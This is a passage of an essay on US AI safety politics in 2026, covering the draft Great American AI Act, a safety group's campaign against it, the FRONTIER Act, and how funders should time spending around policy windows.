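On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have required developers of the most advanced models to be open about their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Independent organisations would also have checked their work, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Leicht adds that the draft would have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, the industry would have got a three-year suspension of state laws on AI development.

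Few people liked the bargain. House Democrats opposed it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups joined them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

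Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Leicht calls the premier safety advocacy group, went further and ran advertisements against Trahan. By his account, the group used them to attack the suspension of state laws and didn't mention the draft's safety provisions. Leicht liked the draft, so he is not neutral, but he describes the group's reasoning fairly. It believed public concern was rising and states would keep passing laws, so Congress would have to offer more later.

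Some evidence supports that belief. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and finds that the number has doubled about every five and a half months. The midterms then went the way the group would have wanted. But Dickens looked briefly at historical examples and concluded that weak regulation leads to stronger regulation more often than not, though he also found counterexamples. If he is right, advocates could have taken the deal and improved it afterwards.

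People who expect very powerful AI soon can use that forecast to argue either way. If it arrives in 2028, a modest law in 2026 is worth much more than a better one in 2029. But a three-year suspension that began in late 2026 would also have stopped the states from acting until after the most dangerous period. Which argument is better depends on whether the federal rules would have been stronger than the laws the states were likely to pass in those three years, and advocates disagree about that.

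Safety groups probably lost little directly by refusing the draft, because even Leicht thinks it was never likely to pass. Suppose their support would have raised its chances from 2% to 10%. Refusing then gave up 8% of the draft's value. It would make up for that loss if it made a later deal, one and a half times as good, about five percentage points more likely. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a group might reject a decent bill that has little chance of passing.

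Leicht worries more about the effect on other politicians, who may conclude that anyone who proposes a compromise on AI safety will face hostile advertisements. The sponsors themselves were not deterred, and seven weeks later they introduced the part on advanced AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names four more sponsors, which makes three from each party. This is only mildly reassuring, since nobody can count the members who decided to stay away. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as waiting in committee. If it doesn't pass by early January, it will expire with this Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under Democratic control.

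### Whether years of attention count as a window

Political interest in AI safety faded after 2023 and returned in 2026. Rapid progress may now keep it high for years, since each new generation of models can cause new alarm. But *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* calls the present "a brief window of attention" and attributes it to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

Policy windows seem to open more often in years of high attention, but attention alone doesn't open one, however long it lasts. In the summer of 2026, for example, the president could sign an order on testing while a House bill with similar aims sat in committee. The new Congress in January and the presidential primaries of early 2028 are likely openings, and a serious incident could create more at any time.

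Under the saving rule, if conditions stay as favourable as they are now, a funder should spend money as fast as good groups can use it, because it will do no more good later. If separate windows open about twice a year, holding some money for a few months can make sense. Even with δ at 0.3, a dollar spent in a window needs to do only 1.15 times as much good as a dollar spent now to justify the wait. The rule doesn't support keeping money for a decade in either case.

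Much of the money waiting at the end of 2026 was held up because Anthropic's employees could not yet sell their shares and Coefficient had not yet found staff to investigate more grants. Nobody had decided what event should release this money or who should receive it, so it was not a useful reserve. While they wait, donors could settle some of this by choosing groups and agreeing on terms with them.

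But they can't make the groups grow faster. The restriction on most employees' shares could last until mid-May 2027, more than four months into the new Congress. The Center for AI Policy took 19 months to reach its full staff of ten. At that pace, a group that started in December 2026 would be fully staffed in July 2028, after the presidential primaries, and one that waited for the employees' money would be fully staffed at about the end of that year. Existing funders would have to pay for the first months and avoid repeating what happened with FTX, when people left their jobs to start AI safety groups with money that disappeared a few months later.
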